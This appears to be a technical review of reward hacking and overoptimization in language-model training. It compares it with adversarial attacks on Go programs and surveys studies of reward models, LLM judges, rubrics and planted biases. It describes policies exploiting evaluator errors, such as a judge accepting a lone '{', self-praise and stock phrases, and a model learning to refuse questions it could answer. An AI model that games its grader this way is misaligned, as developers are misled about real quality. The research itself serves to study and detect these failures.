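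Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested what happens when a policy earns its reward specifically from the evaluator's failures. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, and picked one as the target. If a response scored higher with the target than the starting model's average response did, the attacking policy's reward was

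r_target − λ · r_other

where λ was typically greater than 1. Responses below that threshold always earned less. The attack therefore favored responses that the target scored highly and the other reward model scored very low, which are likely to be bad responses that the target overrates. A much larger reward model provided the gold reward.

An attack succeeded if the target preferred one of two responses and the gold reward favored the other. On test prompts, the attacking policy succeeded 100% of the time. An ordinary policy succeeded 8% of the time after training on the target's score for three times as long as was optimal. A stricter test required the target to rate a response above average while its gold reward was far below the normal range. On that test, the attacking policy succeeded 100% of the time and the ordinary policy 1%.

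The different objectives explain only part of the gap. The attacking policy also had information from a second reward model, and the researchers selected the most promising of its four responses to each prompt. Even so, the reward model had severe errors on every test prompt, and prolonged ordinary training rarely led the policy to them.

### No independent referee

In Go, the rules determine who wins. KataGo can misjudge a position for a hundred moves and still win, so the adversary gains nothing until it captures the loop of KataGo's stones. An experienced player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attacks, noticed that the adversary often reached a winning position and then lost it through its own mistakes several times before winning.

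When a judge's score is the reward, the policy is rewarded as soon as the judge makes a mistake in its favor. The equivalent in Go would be a game scored by KataGo's own estimate of who is ahead. Using the score as the reward makes exploitation more likely, because the policy only has to cause the error, not turn it into a real success.

When there is no referee, a judge that wrongly rejects good answers can also distort what the policy learns. Yue and Vance trained language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was worthwhile only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. To encourage caution, they made the judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

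Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 750 questions. The model correctly answered 12 of these about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former capitals it had previously known, though none of those questions had appeared in training. It still knew most of them. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right. On new questions from the same dataset, its true reward fell from 80.7 to 69.0 on a scale of 0 to 100.

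The usual measurements would not have revealed the problem. Models trained with the strict judges withheld about 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while models trained with random rejections, tuned to make them abstain equally often, withheld 26.6. The judges changed which answers the models withheld, but hardly how many. A developer who sees only the judge's score cannot tell learned errors from improvement, whereas a Go researcher can count wins.

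### One response instead of many moves

KataGo makes half the moves in a game, and any of them might disrupt an adversary's trap, even by accident. An evaluator usually sees a response only after the policy has finished writing it, which makes exploitation easier when a single output can trigger the flaw. Lyu and colleagues tested a 35-billion-parameter judge that accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 85% of problems.

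A Go adversary can also see how KataGo reacts and change its plan, while a policy that writes a single response cannot adapt to the evaluator in this way. Single-response training is therefore less likely to produce exploits that depend on the evaluator's reactions along the way. Longer tasks in which a judge reacts at several points would be closer to Go.

Every Go game also starts from the same empty board, while a language model sees many different prompts, so an exploit that works on only one question is of little use elsewhere. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the judge used to train a model rewarded that model's wrong answers more often than other judges did. The difference was 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones, because the models had mostly memorized rewarded mistakes for individual training questions.

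Errors that apply to many questions did spread, as with the former capitals, and preferences about form spread too. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Varied prompts therefore make narrow exploits less likely to spread but give little protection against exploits that work on almost any prompt.

### An evaluator that changes

Developers of language models can retrain the reward model while the policy is training, using human ratings of the policy's latest outputs. This makes lasting exploitation less likely, because an exploit may stop working after the next update.

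*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges this advantage but warns that the main system may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool people too. Adam Gleave, one of the Go researchers, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagree about how serious the problem is.

The results of retraining have varied. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the reward model's training data as examples of bad responses, and their attack method stopped working after two rounds. In Go, nine rounds of training did not stop new adversaries. But Tseng and colleagues also tested adversaries that had never trained against the intermediate versions of the program, which is a harder test than repeating the same attack method after each update.

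### Six predictions from Go

If learned evaluators behave like Go programs, then:

1. Finding an exploit will take much less computing power than training the evaluator did, at least when the search deliberately targets that evaluator, as it did in the attacks on KataGo.
2. A policy won't need to match the evaluator's skill at the task. It will be able to exploit an evaluator that is far more capable in ordinary use, and it may remain bad at the task itself.
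3. Giving the evaluator more computation for each judgment will make exploits succeed less often but won't eliminate them. Policies trained against an evaluator that uses more computation will learn exploits that better withstand it.
4. Training an evaluator on a known exploit will usually stop that exploit at modest cost. Further training of the policy will then find a variation of the same flaw, or sometimes a different flaw.
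5. An exploit learned against one evaluator will usually fail against another, even if both have the same underlying flaw. The Go player who commented on the attacks explained that different programs misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves on the way there, and the adversary had memorized one program's habits. A person who understands the flaw will be better at adapting the exploit.
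6. Exploitation may begin suddenly after a long period without progress. Gleave recalled that his team considered canceling the training run that produced the cyclic attack, but let it continue because some GPUs were idle. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

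## What happens when a policy is optimized against a fixed reward model?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as a policy is optimized further against a fixed reward model. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell. Two short formulas fit this pattern, and later studies of overoptimization build on them.

### An experiment with a substitute for people

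Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters because each point on such a curve needs ratings of new responses, and paying people for them would have cost too much. This gold model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the researchers labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

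One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000 samples it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model mistakenly scored above the sponge, at 0.55. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labeled its training data, but not how well the gold model reflects what people want.

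Gao and colleagues measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how much the proxy's errors later reduce it. The researchers fit both to data separately for each method, and they attribute the β term mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

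The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer barely beat chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference.

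### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold reward peaks there at α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold reward is α − β − β log d. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance at the peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence there.

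The table works through best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Going well past the peak takes a very large number of samples, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that number. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose just 5% of the gain.

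With the same two values, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = 20, a KL divergence of about 400. This later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because the fitted values differ between the methods and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same change in reward. Some of that divergence comes from changes to the policy's outputs that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different methods, though it is useful for comparing runs of the same method.

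### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

More optimization helps while K is small. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the policy has gained all it can from the existing comparisons, and only more data can raise the gain.

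The proof assumes that each response's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. It then derives two limits on the gain.

KL divergence places one limit on how much reward a policy can gain. A policy that has no information about the rewards earns the average reward. By a standard inequality, a policy whose KL divergence from this one is at most K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over that average, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

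The amount of comparison data sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only the average. At best, the policy can pick the highest of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. That is typically no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average, so this limit grows with the square root of log M.

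Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits by considering a case where all M comparisons are used to compare every pair from a set of about √(2M) responses. This reveals the set's full ranking, so the policy can choose the highest-ranked relevant response. When M is large, the policy's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They used each trained proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached for any number of responses. They also tried a second method, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and repeated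 some tests with noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line in M. Across all ten combinations of proxy, labels and method, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. But for the smallest proxy, plain log M did almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. The experiments strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but give less support to the exact square root.

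If this growth continues, collecting more data becomes a very inefficient way to support more optimization. Each additional unit of useful KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Doubling the maximum gain requires four times the KL divergence, which raises the number of relevant responses the data must cover to its fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000.

A developer cannot use the formula to decide when to stop, because nobody has measured p for a real dataset. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking gold scores on the test prompts, which a developer could not do. They did not train a policy or collect human labels.

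The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward eventually falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the comparisons. A policy that maximizes such an estimate may stop improving as the KL budget grows, but on average it never gets worse. The decline must therefore come from errors in real reward models beyond those caused by limited data.

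### Why rare, large errors matter

The damage from overrated responses depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are light-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially fast as that size grows, as with a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

To see the difference, suppose the gold reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with variance 3. The table gives the average gold reward of responses at each proxy reward. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but produces extreme values much more often.

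| Proxy reward | Average gold reward, normal error | Average gold reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

If the error is normally distributed, the gold reward keeps rising by a fixed fraction of each increase in the proxy reward, a quarter in this case. If the error is heavy-tailed, a moderately high proxy score is evidence of quality, but an extreme one almost certainly reflects a huge error and is only weak evidence of quality.

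*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose the starting policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, with a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy can raise the average proxy reward by at least 10 if 1% of its responses score above 1,000. Such responses are then ten million times as common as before, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 because the other 99% of outputs have hardly changed. The same gain is possible with only 1 response in 100,000 scoring above a million, which lowers the KL divergence to about 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), either change would give a KL divergence of about 10.

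Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the starting one. They name this outcome after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But their theorem shows only that these policies exist, and they think training probably wouldn't reach them. This failure also can't happen when the proxy reward has an upper limit, as it does for judges that score from 0 to 1, though such judges can still reward wrong answers.

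By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

### Errors that depend on quality

The gold reward can also fall when errors are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed, if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. In a small sample, the highest score usually belongs to a correct answer. As the sample grows, the highest score in each group rises in proportion to that group's standard deviation,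 so the wrong answers eventually catch up. This happens at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples. If the larger standard deviation is 1.5, it comes at about 7 samples. A modest difference in the spread of errors can therefore determine whether anyone sees a decline.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the gold reward under best-of-n can decline only if, somewhere in the ranking, responses with higher scores are worse on average. For large n, the top of the ranking matters most, since with 64 samples about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. In one simulated case where the gold reward declined, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 83%, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. In other simulations,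 *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reversed the ranking of only the best responses. Performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew.

Dependence between the gold reward and the error does not always do such harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers a case where the two are jointly normal. As long as the gold reward varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy keeps raising the gold reward, whatever the correlation between them. The paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outcomes, so selection drives the gold reward down to its minimum.

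### What the errors of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models because the models' errors are hard to observe. One, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and its scores looked roughly normally distributed. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, also gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

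Random samples seldom include the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and an average proxy reward only about 0.02 higher. Choosing the best of more than a million ordinary responses would result in the same KL divergence. A KL penalty would therefore have made this exploit a very poor choice.

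Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not affect best-of-n sampling, but it makes extreme scores far more influential in reinforcement learning. When they trained with these rewards and a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

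In another experiment, they left the scores unchanged and trained a policy to send raw token sequences to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, without showing it the prompt. The resulting scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the reward from a separate evaluator rose and then fell. Training against a reward model can therefore reach a heavy tail, but this setup removes the constraints that normally keep a policy's output readable.

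Gui and colleagues looked directly for declines in accuracy by having reward models choose among up to 32 responses to questions with checkable answers, across 65 combinations of task and reward model. Declines caused by the highest-scoring responses were rare, and all occurred in code generation. In separate tests on mathematics with up to 256 answers per problem, they found no clear decline when reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one reward model was given only the answer, accuracy on the harder problems peaked at 4 answers per problem and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256.

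The existing measurements are thus mostly consistent with light-tailed scores, yet the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments still fell. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors in those experiments depended on quality. But they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

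### Training directly on preferences

Developers can also skip the separate reward model. Under a KL penalty of strength β (not the β in the overoptimization curves), the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this formula in reverse. Any policy π can be treated as optimal for some reward, and that reward is β log(π / π_start) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy so that the reward predicts people's choices. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, without generating any responses.

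In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. The gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

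Performance under all three methods showed the same rise and fall as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for DPO's known length bias did not remove the problem.

The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the results do not show which formula is right.

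These results weaken one argument for the comparison with Go. DPO training never scores the policy's own outputs with an evaluator, so the policy cannot search for outputs that an evaluator overrates the way the Go adversaries searched for KataGo's blunders. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward to a training objective that leaves the policy underconstrained. A gold reward that rises and then falls therefore does not by itself show that a policy has found an evaluator's weak points by trial and error.

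### Gradual decline and sudden failure

The decline that Gao and colleagues measured looks quite different from the cyclic adversary's sudden success against KataGo. The gold reward changed so gradually that early measurements predicted later ones. One likely reason is that a reward model scores a slightly more appealing response slightly higher, so the policy can improve its score in small steps. In Go, by contrast, an adversary that has built most of its trap still loses if it fails to capture the loop.

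Averaging over prompts also makes the curves smoother. When the selected answer to the question about holes and water switched from a sponge to a tornado, its gold reward changed abruptly. Such changes happen at different points for different prompts, so the average declines gradually.

The experiments also had limited power to detect a sudden failure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that stronger models might break the smooth trends. Best-of-n sampling can also miss rare errors. If one response in a million triggered a severe error, only about 6% of sets of 60,000 responses would include one, so the average would barely change.

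## What happens when the evaluator is a language-model judge?

For open-ended tasks, many developers now use language models as judges, alongside reward models or instead of them. A judge can follow written instructions and explain its reasoning before it gives a score. It may also need far less human labeling. But judges also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

### From reward models to judges

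DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has changed its approach several times. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it preferred fixed rules wherever they could judge an answer, such as comparing final answers in mathematics or running tests on code, because rules are hard to exploit. For creative writing and other tasks without a definite answer, it used a reward model. DeepSeek included the written reasoning behind each score in that model's training data, partly to reduce reward hacking.

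A month later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company explained why it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

DeepSeek still needed reward models to make R1 helpful and safe. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, so the reward model learned its scalar score from a language model's judgments. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

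This short period of training seems to have worked. Over the whole final stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62% to 88%, and its Codeforces rating also improved. But a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval, so some of the gain there could come from preferences that the two evaluators share.

DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check, it now writes rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, training the same network to answer and to grade. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust. This judge changes as the policy does, unlike the frozen KataGo. But because the two share weights, they may also share blind spots, as copies of a Go program do in self-play.

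Other developers have adopted similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though companies often document these methods only in part. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to make rubrics harder to exploit, calls rubric training standard for tasks without checkable answers.

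### Two ways for a rubric score to be wrong

A rubric can list faults as well as merits. Mahmoud and colleagues give the general formula:

reward = (weight of merits present + weight of faults absent) / total weight

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for listing three symptoms, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and why, and 2 for not inventing statistics. A response that lists the symptoms and invents no statistics, but only says "see a doctor if you are worried", should earn 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. If the judge accepts that vague advice as an explanation, the response earns 1.0.

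Here the judge has made a mistake, and a better judge would correct it. But if the three symptoms are wrong and the rubric doesn't require them to be right, even a perfect judge would give full credit, because the fault lies in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes the same distinction between exploiting a judge's biases and satisfying the letter of a rubric.

Exploiting a judge's mistakes resembles exploiting the positions KataGo misjudges, whereas exploiting an omission in the grading criteria is more like winning fairly at a badly designed game.

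### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The policy was never given the rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. All other settings were the same. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

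Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 300 new prompts and computed

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, suppose the judge credits three criteria that it did not credit at the previous test, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject the one with weight 3, and only two reject the one with weight 2, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

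The table compares the runs. The middle column shows the share of all criteria that the judge credited but most of the panel rejected, measured on the untrained policy's responses.

| Run | Wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
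| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rates start much higher than the error rates because they count only credited criteria. In medicine, the untrained policy met only about a quarter of its criteria by weight, so even a judge that wrongly credits 10% of all criteria gets about a third of its credits wrong. Newly credited criteria probably also include many borderline cases. The high starting level is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, but the rise under GPT-4o-mini is much stronger. The pattern recurred with larger policies.

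The policy did improve under the weak judge. In medicine, its average reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's reward kept rising until about the end, so it could not be used to tell when to stop training.

A similar decline appeared on HealthBench, an outside test that contains medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that score. The weak judge's run looks like the gradual overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found with reward models, but its final policy still scored higher than the untrained one.

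Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may be the panel's own mistakes. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less often, which supports the comparison between the two judges. However, each configuration had only one training run, so random differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

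The researchers also found a way to tell, without using the panel, when improvement stopped. They had the policy write responses with the rubric, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. In every run, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked.

With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 from the panel, about twice the highest score it reached without the rubric while training under the weak judge. The policy could therefore already satisfy most criteria when shown them. Training could not reveal the hidden rubric for a new question, but it could teach habits that satisfy many rubrics, such as covering more topics.

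### The mistakes that training multiplied

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. A language model described why each judgment had failed, and another sorted the descriptions into three types:

- Partial satisfaction (36%). The judge gave full credit for part of a requirement. For example, a criterion might ask for a treatment and its main risk, and the response names only the treatment.
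- Implied content (35%). The judge filled in something the response never said, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- Imprecise matching (29%). The judge accepted a related idea, or a passage on the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy mostly learned to produce more of the near misses it was already producing, unlike the cyclic adversary in Go, which developed a new trap. These categories are broad enough that one could hide a new trick, but the policy showed no sign of suddenly switching to a different kind of response.

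The choice of judge also matters when a policy operates a computer. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained an agent on tasks in three applications and graded every attempt twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with fixed rules that checked the outcome. Over 75 steps, the pass rate rose 25.0 points more under a judge called CUAJudge than under the rules. The excess was 4.2 points for SeekJudge, the paper's own judge, and 2.9 points for another called OS-Themis.

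OS-Themis was stricter than the rules, passing fewer attempts throughout training. A strict judge can still be exploited, since it may reject many good attempts and accept some bad ones, but here the unconfirmed gain was small.

### How quickly training finds a planted bias

A judge's natural mistakes overlap, which makes it hard to say when a policy discovered one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward:

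reward = clean score + α · b

An ordinary rubric judge gives the clean score, which lies between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so the feature was worth half of a perfect clean score.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers tested four biases on HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The biases favored certain words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format. Each of the eight runs had one bias.

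The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the total and clean scores and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
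| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Polite or reassuring tone | Not during the run | Not given |
| HealthBench | Fixed format | Not during the run | Not given |

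The odds ratio is the odds that a good response contains the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does, measured over the first 60 steps. A response is good if its clean score is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. If 10% of good responses and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83) = 0.54.

Within each task, the policy exploited features sooner when their ratios were higher. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rewarding good work also reinforces features that often accompany it. Self-praise tended to accompany bad work, so the clean score counteracted the bonus. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three exploited biases per task.

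It also doesn't explain why the policy never exploited two of the biases. The researchers think these features were too rare in their setting for the policy to find them in time. An odds ratio doesn't measure rarity, since a very rare feature can still appear mostly in good responses. But their suggestion agrees with Lyu and colleagues' results on rare junk answers.

Once exploitation began, it usually grew fast. The share of HealthBench responses with phrases like "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The three-part format was the exception and took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. An exploit that is hard for the policy to write therefore seems to spread more slowly.

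A larger bonus mainly made exploitation start earlier. With α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, exploitation of the "feel free" bias began at steps 133, 91 and 70, and its later growth from 20% to 60% took 29, 18 and 20 steps. For the three-part format, the size of the bonus barely affected the speed of growth.

These runs resemble the Go attacks in one respect, which is that some policies made no visible use of a bias for hundreds of steps and then adopted it quickly. But a planted bias is much easier to exploit than KataGo's weakness, because a single phrase can earn the bonus on any prompt. Policies often learned to exploit an error this large and simple, but the experiment did not measure how often real judges have one.

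How much a policy's performance suffered depended on which bias it learned to exploit. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy that learned the polite tone scored 43.2 and the one that learned the "feel free" phrases scored 44.4, so both lost much of the benefit of training but did no worse than the untrained policy. The one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three policies that exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored below the untrained policy.

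Individual responses often looked harmless. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked a language model to look for exploitation in samples from 16 separate training steps, it missed three of the six cases. An agent that could compare early and late responses and count suspicious features detected all six, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 training steps.

### When the rubric leaves something out

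A strong judge greatly reduced the exploitation of mistakes, but it did not guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained medical policy with the final policy trained with the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without them.

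The table shows their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that statements were true or that unwanted content was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

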